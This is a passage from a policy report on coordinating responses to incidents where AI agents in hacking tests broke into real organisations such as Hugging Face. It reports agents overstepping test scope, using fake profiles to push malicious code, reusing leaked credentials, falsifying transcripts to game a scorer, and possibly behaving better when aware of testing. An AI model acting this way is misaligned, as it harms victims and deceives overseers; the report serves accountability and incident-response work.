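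Hugging Face's investigators found traces of both the outside launch point and the Organization 1 account before they knew whose model had attacked them. During those days, only Hugging Face could warn the two services. Even an organisation that is still fighting off an intruder can spare the time to send a two-line message to the service's security team, and doing so may cut off the intruder's base. Once the developer knows that its model was responsible, it should send its own notice even if the victim has already written, because it can give a fuller list of what the model did on the service.

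If the developer knows only an account name, it has to rely on the service to warn the customer. The developer should still check that the warning arrived, since otherwise each company could reasonably assume that the other had warned the customer.

OpenAI named Modal in its technical report but left Organization 1 anonymous. Naming Modal gave it a chance to reassure its other customers publicly. Anonymity spares Organization 1 from association with an attack it did not cause. Either choice is defensible, and the intermediary should normally decide whether to be named, unless its other customers need to know which service was involved so they can check their accounts.

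### When the tester is a government body

AISI began a routine hacking evaluation for its own purposes on 25 July. Three days later, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the test.

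The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic's model created online profiles and used them to press a software developer to approve malicious code for an open-source project. The developer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that Anthropic's agent had left in public. A GitHub investigator looking into that token would have found the work of both companies' models mixed together, and neither company could have explained it from its own model's runs alone.

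AISI had the records of both models' runs and had decided to leave internet access open, so it was the right body to notify those affected. An AISI spokesperson told The Record that it had notified affected people and platforms. Unlike Irregular, AISI also published the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection. But OpenAI heard about the case only on 3 August, six days after AISI detected it and a day before it became public. OpenAI might have used those days to look for the same behaviour in its other tests.

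The organisation whose purposes a test served should generally send the first notice. That was AISI for its own tests and each developer for Irregular's, because the developers had commissioned the work and would use the results. In the Irregular case, Anthropic wrote to its victims itself, and Google says its security team did the same. OpenAI wrote only that "affected third parties were notified", and Irregular says it "ensured" that this happened, but neither says who sent the messages or when.

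A contract can specify in advance who will notify the victim. If no contract does, the contractor should give the developer the victim's identity and the relevant records on the day it finds them. If the developer has not written to the victim by the next day, the contractor should do so itself, because two notices are a nuisance but much less harmful than none.

### Running the case

Coordination starts with a list of everyone who shares whatever failed. If a test environment failed, the list includes every client that used it. If a model attacked a real target, the list should also include everyone else who is testing that model, a group that is easy to overlook. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on Thursday 23 July. On Saturday 25 July, AISI started a test of an Anthropic model with internet access deliberately left open. AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and might have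 gone ahead anyway, but a warning on Friday would have given it a new reason to reconsider.

One organisation then has to lead the response. Irregular, the contractor, knew all its clients, but the fault was in its own environment. Anthropic knew about the problem first, but Google and Meta could hardly be expected to send a competitor records of their unreleased models. The organisation that finds the problem can lead for the first day, while the contractor calls its clients, and then hand over to a neutral coordinator. CERT/CC coordinates the response to software flaws, although matching victims across several developers would be new work for such a body.

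The coordinator's most useful job would be to ask each developer, in confidence, which organisations were affected, and to check whether more than one developer had named the same organisation. If Anthropic and Meta had both named the same company, the coordinator could have arranged for it to receive a single, complete account without showing either developer the other's transcripts.

Each party needs different information, and most of it can't wait for a common date:

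| Party | Needs at once | Can wait | Should not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | Everything that any developer's model did in its systems | Analysis of why the models did it | Other affected organisations' names |
| Other developers and testers | The fault, the dates and how to check for it | The full analysis | Rivals' transcripts; names of organisations their models did not enter |
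| Software vendor | The flaw, and where a model has exploited it | The wider story of the incident | The affected organisation's name, without its consent |
| Intermediary | The accounts used, the times and any files left there | The full analysis | Data taken from the affected organisation |
| Public | Anything people need to protect themselves | The cause and the number of developers and victims | Working details of an unpatched flaw |

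Public disclosure should come about a week after the last known developer has been told. CERT/CC's 45-day period, counted from 27 July, would have ended on 10 September, far too late for a fault that Irregular had already fixed. The coordinator could extend the week once, for instance if an affected organisation shows that publicity would expose a vulnerability it is still fixing. A software flaw should have its own date under ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure, so that a slow patch delays only the technical details.

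The common date never applies to warnings to affected organisations or to legally required reports. Any party may go public before that date if people are at risk and nobody can reach them privately, as with the unidentified owners of machines that ran Claude's harmful package. That party should tell the coordinator first if there is time. If a journalist has the story, the coordinator should bring the date forward for everyone, which is fairer than leaving one company to respond alone.

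A company that refuses to take part can keep its name out of the joint statement but can't delay the others. In August, such a statement would have reported that four developers were involved and named three. Findings made after the agreed date need their own notice, as Anthropic's January incident did when it was discovered in August. The company that makes the finding should send that notice without waiting for the group to agree on another date.

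## Preserving evidence and sharing it with the victim

Once the right people know about an intrusion, they still have to work out what the model did. The developer can see what the model tried to do, while the affected organisation can see what happened to its systems.

### What each side holds

| Evidence | Originating developer | Affected organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Transcripts of the commands the model issued and the replies it received | Server logs of the requests that arrived and their effects |
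| Setting | Prompts, test configuration and the exact model version | Its network layout, permissions and usual activity |
| Traffic | Network logs from the test environment | Records of incoming connections |
| Data | Copies that the model took | The originals, any altered files, and knowledge of what the data was worth |

Hugging Face reconstructed much of the intrusion using only evidence it could gather itself. Its reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face was lucky to be able to retrieve some of the agents' logs from their outside launch point while it was stopping the intrusion. Its investigators also deciphered most of the material that the agents had encrypted. They would have had much less evidence if the agents had left fewer traces.

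Hugging Face still misjudged, or at least oversimplified, the agents' motive, believing they had broken in to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. This also affects the clean-up, because an organisation that thinks the intruder wanted answers may check only the files that contain them. Wijk and colleagues also estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack, a number nobody could have worked out reliably from Hugging Face's servers.

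OpenAI's evidence was also incomplete. The transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. OpenAI could see that agents had downloaded a 731 MB private file from a Hugging Face user's account, but it needed Hugging Face's knowledge of the platform to put such thefts in context. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and that the only customer records they had read were operational data about searches.

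### Freezing the records

The developer should first turn off anything that automatically deletes or overwrites records. It then needs to save the transcripts, prompts, network logs and test configuration, along with the exact version of the model, since a later version may behave differently when investigators try to repeat a decision. Pustozerova and colleagues add the agent's memory, permissions, connected tools and any messages between agents to this list. An agent assembles many of these as it works, so the conditions that led to an incident may have existed only during that run.

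Responders also need to contain the intrusion, which can destroy evidence. AISI ended its tests and quarantined the affected environments, according to Pinsent Masons. Quarantine stops further harm while leaving a machine as it was. If a team has to rebuild a machine, it should copy the disk first or, if there isn't time, at least write down what it erased.

Delay can make a saved copy of the evidence less trustworthy. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. A copy made on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, would have been more trustworthy.

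EU law requires organisations to keep certain AI logs for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January, and the company found it in August. A developer that kept its transcripts for only six months would probably have deleted the evidence before looking for it, and the affected organisation may well have overwritten its own logs by then. Two years would be a safer minimum for keeping transcripts of hacking tests.

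### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, when they received it and what they did with it. It lets an outsider check that a file is the one investigators originally collected. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that legal proceedings may require verifiable evidence of this kind, and they advise designing agent systems from the start to collect it.

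The person who copies a file should calculate its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The same person then records the hash, the machine the file came from, the time (with the time zone) and their own name. Investigators work only on duplicates. Each time someone hands the file to another team or company, the recipient calculates the hash again and signs for the file.

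A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since it was collected. It doesn't prove that the file was accurate to begin with, which matters when an intruder controlled the machine that produced it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents controlled the launch point, so Hugging Face was right to compare the logs from that machine with its own records.

That machine also belonged to a customer of Modal, so retrieving evidence from it may require permission. A victim that finds useful logs on somebody else's system should ask the owner or the hosting company to preserve and supply them. Retrieving them directly might be faster, but it could be another unauthorised entry and might give a court a reason to reject the evidence.

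### Indicators first, then timelines, then transcripts

The developer and the victim should exchange indicators of compromise on the first day, because these are short and both security teams can search for them immediately. Indicators like these linked OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's on 20 July. Before sending its indicators, each side should check whether any account names among them belong to another victim.

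Over the next few days, the two teams can build a timeline that matches each action in the transcripts to its effect in the victim's logs. The entries in this example are invented.

| Developer's transcript | Victim's log | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the database, 02:14:10 | Login, 02:17:17 | 3 min 7 s |
| Download a customer table, 02:20:41 | Download, 02:23:48 | 3 min 7 s |
| Delete a table, 02:31:05 | No entry | – |
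| No entry | New administrator account, 02:40:30 | – |

The two records' times for each of the first two actions differ by 3 minutes and 7 seconds, so the clocks probably disagree by that amount. The deletion may have failed, or one of the records may be wrong, and the victim can find out by looking for the table. The new account is more urgent because it may still work, whether the transcript has a gap or a second intruder is in the system. If the transcript has no times for individual actions, investigators can match the order and content of the actions and take the times from the victim's log.

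The developer can then send selected transcripts, focusing on the passages that the timeline left unexplained. If several runs attacked the same organisation, that organisation should receive extracts from all of them. In Anthropic's most serious July incident, for example, four runs attacked one company, and the transcript of the worst run might not show everything the other three had changed.

All this takes skilled people a good deal of time. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements to AI security. The participants put information and incident sharing second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, which has a commercial interest in the subject.)

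### When the records are incomplete or false

Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read were missing a small amount of activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent history. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 transcripts were falsified so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler fakes than the small experiments they found.

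A developer therefore can't settle a dispute by pointing to a transcript and saying the model never opened a certain file. The victim's logs may be unreliable as well. OpenAI's agents had full control of at least one Hugging Face production server, and an intruder with that much control can often edit the machine's logs. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from what it called "decoy activity".

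The best check is a record that the intruder could not reach, such as a log that the server immediately copied to separate storage or a cloud provider's own list of connections. If the transcript and an independent log differ, investigators should normally prefer the log and keep the discrepancy in the timeline. To protect people, the victim should assume the worse of the two accounts is true until someone disproves it.

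### Sharing labels

Before exchanging evidence, both sides need to agree on who else may see it. Security teams commonly use FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a set of four labels that define how widely a recipient may share information. A stricter form of the amber label limits sharing to the recipient's organisation.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example after a model's break-in |
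|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of another victim, shared by consent |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Transcripts and the matched timeline |
| TLP:AMBER | Also the recipient's clients, if they need to know | A warning that the victim's customers have to act on |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels | Indicators for other security teams |
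| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public advisory |

The sender puts the label in the email's subject line and at the top and bottom of each page of a document. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows needs the sender's explicit permission.

TLP:AMBER lets a recipient share information with its clients, which FIRST defines as people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from it. Irregular's clients include several AI developers, so if a developer sent it a transcript marked TLP:AMBER, Irregular might pass parts of it to a competitor without breaking the label's rules. TLP:AMBER+STRICT prevents that, but it also stops a victim from showing the transcript to an outside forensic firm. The developer can solve this by naming the victim's forensic firm, lawyers and insurer as permitted readers when it sends the transcript.

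CISA notes that the Traffic Light Protocol isn't legally binding, and FIRST did not design it to cover encryption or licensing. A label alone does not stop a developer from using a victim's logs to train a model. The parties should add a sentence limiting use of the material to the investigation, repairs, and legal duties or claims. They should also write down that no label prevents the victim from reporting to a regulator or the police.

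### When commercial models refuse to read the evidence

Hugging Face had thousands of actions to analyse while it was still responding to the intrusion, so it used AI. Its staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which had to include large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face, the filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

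The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. This took hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and stolen credentials from going to another company.

Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty while working at OpenAI's offices as invited investigators. OpenAI's filters obstructed their analysis until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters for hacking. If invited investigators needed a special version, an ordinary company with an intruder in its network is unlikely to get past the filters by explaining its situation.

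Willison called the case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face did not present its experience as an argument against safety filters. The filters exist because attackers also ask models to explain attack code. A provider that accepted every claim to be a victim would soon receive many false ones. The better remedy is to verify defenders before they need urgent help. Hugging Face advises organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. Small organisations may not have the hardware, so their security contractor or a national response team would need to keep a model ready for them.

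### Whether to use the originating developer's tools

By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more freedom to use its models for security work. OpenAI described this as support for improving Hugging Face's defences. The offer is useful because few victims could afford analysis on the scale of that by Wijk and colleagues, who used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days.

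The victim should not depend on the developer's models to work out what happened. Using them would mean sending evidence for a possible legal claim to the company that might have to defend against it. The developer could also see the victim's questions, or withdraw access during the investigation.

The analysis may be biased because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocuous description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they doubted that they would have noticed if it had lied.

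A victim can sensibly use the developer's models to search for weaknesses in its own software or to give a second opinion on a finished analysis. Hugging Face was well placed to do this because it had started its reconstruction with open models before the two companies made contact. The main account of the attack should come from a model that had no part in it, and people should check samples of the work, since GLM-5.2 can make mistakes too. If the victim accepts the developer's help, it should get a written promise that the developer won't train on the victim's material or let the developer's legal team see it.

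### Stolen data in the developer's hands

After the break-in, the developer may have its victim's passwords, source code and customer records. OpenAI's agents took Hugging Face credentials and private data and left copies in several places, including the message board, the Organization 1 account and public datasets on Hugging Face. The transcripts contain more copies, so any employee or outside reviewer who opens an unredacted transcript may see the victim's secrets.

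Other agents may also see the credentials. During the attack, one group of OpenAI's agents posted a Hugging Face production credential on the message board, and a separate run later picked it up and used it. The same day it finds such material, the developer should move all of it to encrypted storage that no model can reach, and log every time a person opens it. It should also keep the affected transcripts out of training data, because nobody can reliably remove a secret from a model that has learned it.

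Deleting everything at once would be wrong. If the model also deleted the victim's records, as in one of Anthropic's incidents, the developer may have the only surviving copy. The stolen data may also contain the only clues to who the other victims are, such as the unidentified owners of machines that ran Claude's harmful package.

| Material | First | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and tokens | Seal, and tell the victim which ones to replace | Delete once the victim confirms that they no longer work, keeping a hash |
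| Records that the model deleted or altered | Return a copy within a day | Delete after the victim has restored and checked them |
| Personal data | Seal, and list the affected records for the victim | Delete within 30 days of the victim's written agreement |
| Source code and business files | Seal, and offer to return a copy | Delete within 30 days of the victim's written agreement |
| Copies on outside services | Preserve one copy, then ask the service to remove the rest | Treat the preserved copy like the original material |

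These time limits are suggestions. Staff must never test whether a stolen password still works, since that would be another break-in. If a court case or police investigation requires either side to keep the material, a neutral custodian, such as an outside forensic firm, should hold it instead of the developer.

The victim may not own everything the model took. The 731 MB file came from a Hugging Face user's account, so that user should have a say before anyone deletes the last copy or gives it to a third party. The developer can usually contact the user through the platform. After deleting the material, the developer should give the victim a signed list of what it deleted, from which systems, including backups, and on what date.

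### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, and US law gives related protection to material prepared for a lawsuit. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers to strengthen their argument for keeping the investigators' reports confidential. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike, a security company, as one of the outside experts "retained to assist counsel".

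A company has some good reasons to keep its investigation privileged. Employees may speak more openly about their mistakes if the other side's lawyers are unlikely to read the interview, and the company needs candid advice on whether it broke the law. Giving a privileged report to the victim could also forfeit the privilege, since the victim may become an opponent in court.

The victim needs facts, however, and in US law a fact, such as what a server log recorded on 11 July, does not become privileged because someone tells it to a lawyer. The developer's engineers can prepare the indicators, timeline and extracts for sharing as part of the ordinary response, while its lawyers keep their assessment of blame in separate documents. OpenAI published a detailed technical report even though some of its experts were working for its lawyers, so having experts work for lawyers need not prevent disclosure.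 Rules on privilege differ between countries, and a developer with victims in several countries should take legal advice before sharing any files.

A developer should not offer evidence in return for a promise not to sue. The victim can't judge what its legal claim is worth until it has seen the evidence, and it needs the same evidence to protect its customers.

### What each side may ask for

Anthropic said it left most of its transcripts unpublished to protect the affected organisations. That reason does not justify keeping a victim from seeing the parts about its own systems.

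| Material | Why the victim wants it | Why the developer may hesitate | Fair outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run on the victim's systems, with the results | To find every change | They include working attack methods | Hand over in full |
| The model's reasoning about the victim | To learn what it was looking for and what it planned next | It may reveal trade secrets about training | Hand over the relevant passages, or let the victim read them on site |
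| Prompts and test settings | To check whether a person chose the target | Future models may learn the test | Hand over the instructions that applied; withhold unrelated tasks and answers |
| Passages about other victims | To trace the route of the attack | Those victims have their own right to confidentiality | Replace each name with a consistent label |
| Unpatched flaws in other companies' software | To check its own copies | A leak would expose other users | Name the product and a workaround at once; give details if the victim runs it |
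| The model itself | To repeat the attack | It is valuable, and dangerous if it leaks | Withhold, but run reasonable tests that the victim requests |
| Lawyers' advice | To support a claim | Privilege | Withhold |

OpenAI calls the unidentified storage service "Organization 1", and this consistent label lets readers follow the service through the whole technical report without learning which company it is. Trade secrets deserve less protection when the victim's safety is at stake, especially because the victim can agree to keep them confidential. When a developer removes something, it should mark the gap and give the reason, so that the victim can tell a redaction from missing data.

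The affected organisation may also withhold some information. Its logs contain information about customers unconnected with the attack, and it has little reason to give a full map of its network to a company whose model has just broken in. It should still share the indicators of compromise and the log entries that match the model's activity. Without them, the developer may not find a run that its own search missed, and that run may have reached someone else.

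## Letting outsiders investigate

Even a developer that hands over all the right records still decides which questions to ask about its own model, and an outside investigator can ask different ones. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each invited METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate, but on very different terms.

### Why the developer's own account needs checking

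An honest developer can be wrong about its own model. In July, Anthropic accepted that Claude had mistaken real systems for a simulation. It corrected this in September, partly because of an experiment. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but someone who had only its July account could not have found the mistake.

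The developer also has a stake in the answer. If the model misread a badly configured test, the remedy is to fix the test, but if it was reckless, the developer may have to retrain or delay a model it hopes to sell.

Even the prospect of an outside check can help. Anthropic found its fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR's investigation had begun.

### Who could investigate

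| Investigator | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic firm hired by the developer | CrowdStrike, for OpenAI | Long experience of tracing intruders | The client can keep the findings confidential |
| Unpaid research group | METR and Redwood Research | Understands how models behave, and wants to publish | Needs the developer's permission, and will need it again next time |
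| Government investigator | AISI | Has no product to sell | May lack legal powers, or have played a part in the event |
| Standing accident board | None yet for AI | Can compel evidence and normally publishes | Slow, and only a legislature can create one |

A security company such as CrowdStrike, which worked for OpenAI's lawyers, is well suited to finding out which machines an intruder reached and whether the intruder is still there. But its client chooses the questions, and the lawyers may be able to keep the answers confidential under legal privilege. Readers can infer from the mention of CrowdStrike that OpenAI had expert help, but not that CrowdStrike agrees with everything OpenAI published.

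AISI investigated the misbehaviour in its own test and published its findings on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Both organisations found it the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, as Anthropic had leaned towards thinking in September, or they may have realised they were being tested. The second explanation is much less reassuring, and it might have received less weight if Anthropic's report had been the only one.

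However, AISI had a stake in the findings because it had run the test and left the internet connection open. Someone else should therefore judge its precautions.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

On 29 July OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under human control. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them the computing credits for their analysis. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

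Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, including the 700 or so that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, though the answer could shift some of the blame onto the test. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes.

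OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes. They could still tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. In a statement at the front, they report no important redactions beyond those they mark in the text.

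For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board. The researchers then checked how complete the collection was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the run that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

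Other limits were harder to overcome. The researchers could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. The AI that read the transcripts for them also made mistakes that they took some time to notice. In one case it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The researchers also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had locked away by then. OpenAI could perhaps have restarted it under supervision for a few experiments. Without such experiments, their conclusions about motive rest mostly on what the agents wrote and did. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos 5 is a good reason to treat such evidence cautiously.

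### Was it independent?

Some readers objected that no other industry would call an investigation on these terms independent. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, but the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June to let the tests continue fell within the period covered but outside the investigation's seven questions. Hugging Face might reasonably want to know whether OpenAI had been negligent, but the investigation was not set up to determine that.

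Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a broader objection in The Guardian. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them as saying that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". A research group that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. Wijk and colleagues worried that their work might discourage developers from letting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected some decisions they made while drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their findings, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been more critical.

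The investigation did produce facts that the public would not otherwise have had. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits the outside researchers with the two headline counts and with correcting the common belief that the agents wanted the answers to their test. She also noticed that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues do describe the instructions, which told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also drew on the outsiders' findings when writing its own report.

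OpenAI can fairly cite the investigation as good evidence of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but it provides very little evidence about how well OpenAI ran its tests or responded to the attack.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR covering all four of its incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

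These terms are much better than OpenAI's, at least on paper. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify who controls redactions, which could matter as much as access.

METR had apparently not published its findings by 9 November. If the eight weeks began on the day of Anthropic's announcement, they ended on 4 November. A report also takes time to write, so the wait was not yet a bad sign.

METR published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn, but neither is the missing report. Both concern Anthropic's August assessment of the risks from its models. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that assessment. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes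 it hard to judge a reviewer's record, because if Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have known.

The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A group that depends on a company's cooperation can therefore disagree with it in public.

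### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had set out its proposal on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic log of incidents in which their agents act against the wishes of developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in May, in a study of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

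Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it. They might also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour went away.

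The two agreements gave METR only part of this.

| What METR's proposal asks for | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run the models involved | Not for the main model | Not mentioned |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, selected by OpenAI's searches | Transcripts from the incidents and from other periods |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
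| Searches of the training data | Outside the scope | Not mentioned |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks, with extensions |

METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. It did roughly this at OpenAI, where publication came four weeks after the agreement. The risk is that no broader investigation follows, because a developer that has published an outsider's report is under less pressure to let anyone study how it trained the model. Its most valuable secrets are also in that training process.

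The cause may sometimes be impossible to find. Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. An outside team might have done no better, but it could have confirmed that the search was thorough.

### The comparison with air-accident boards

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body that investigates serious AI incidents. It would be based on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States.

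The most obvious difference is in its powers. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators have to preserve wreckage and records for it. Nobody has to invite it. By contrast, the public scrutiny of OpenAI in Washington has relied largely on requests:

- On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors, as MeriTalk reported.
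- Members of the House complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office.
- On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman with questions that included the restrictions on independent investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.
- Altman declined an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, whom Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes. METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify.

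The NTSB also supplements its small staff with outside specialists. It makes airlines and manufacturers parties to an investigation so that their engineers can help, but does not let them send lawyers or insurers as their representatives. An AI board would need a similar arrangement, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who know how its test systems fit together. It would also need enough computing power for a model, preferably one from another company, to read millions of pages of transcripts.

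The NTSB, the US transport accident board, looks for the probable cause of an accident and does not decide who is legally liable. US law keeps its final reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and use the underlying facts as evidence. The same rule might suit AI incidents, since engineers could explain their mistakes to investigators without the final report being used against their company in such a lawsuit, and a victim such as Hugging Face could still sue.

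The NTSB publishes its findings even if the airline objects. It also makes safety recommendations, which it can't enforce. It keeps some material confidential, including most cockpit voice recordings, and Arnold and Llerena propose that Congress also protect some of a developer's confidential information. They would limit investigations to incidents that meet clear criteria and give one agency priority, so that a company doesn't have to deal with several sets of investigators at once.

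An accident board has drawbacks too. A major air-accident investigation often takes a year or more, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. A board would also have to compete with AI developers for staff. It would work best if it operated alongside quicker investigations by groups like METR and had the power to take over their evidence and ask the questions that the developer had excluded.

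### Minimum terms, and signs of a weak investigation

Until such a board exists, investigators have to negotiate their terms. They should turn down work that does not meet the terms in the first column below, or at least tell readers which ones are missing. The second column lists what readers can look for in the finished report.

| Minimum term | Sign that the investigator did not get it |
|---|---|
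| Freedom to follow the evidence beyond the agreed dates and into the company's own decisions | The period ends before the incident does, or no employee's decision comes up |
| A list of all relevant runs, from which the investigator can choose samples | The company selected the records, and nobody checked what was missing |
| Supervised use of the models involved | Claims about motive rest only on what the model wrote |
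| Private interviews with staff, including those who handled the alerts | The investigator spoke only to people whom the company put forward |
| The right to extend the work | The deadline matches a product launch or a hearing |
| No company veto, and redactions only for stated reasons | The report does not mention redactions at all |
| The right to describe every restriction | Readers can't tell what the investigator asked for and did not get |
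| No payment that depends on the findings, and disclosure of all other support | The report does not explain who paid |
| Evidence from the affected organisation as well as the developer | The victim's logs play no part |

If the developer will not grant the other rights, the investigator should still insist on the right to describe restrictions. Readers can then decide how far to discount the findings, as they can with the METR and Redwood report. The investigator should also publish the terms on the day the work starts. If the developer then blocks the report, or the investigator quits, the public will still know that an investigation took place and what it was meant to cover.

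Readers should check an investigation's scope before its findings, because finding no evidence of a problem means little if the investigators didn't look for one. Careful wording is a good sign. For example, Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's attestation that its transcripts were unredacted, and add that they noticed no evidence of redaction themselves. A weaker report might have called the transcripts complete.

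## Telling the public

An outside investigation takes weeks, and by then most people have formed their view of an incident from what the companies announced in the first few days. Early announcements also matter because customers may need to replace their passwords and other developers may need to check their own tests.

### How the Hugging Face story came out

| Date | Published by | What it added or corrected |
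|---|---|---|
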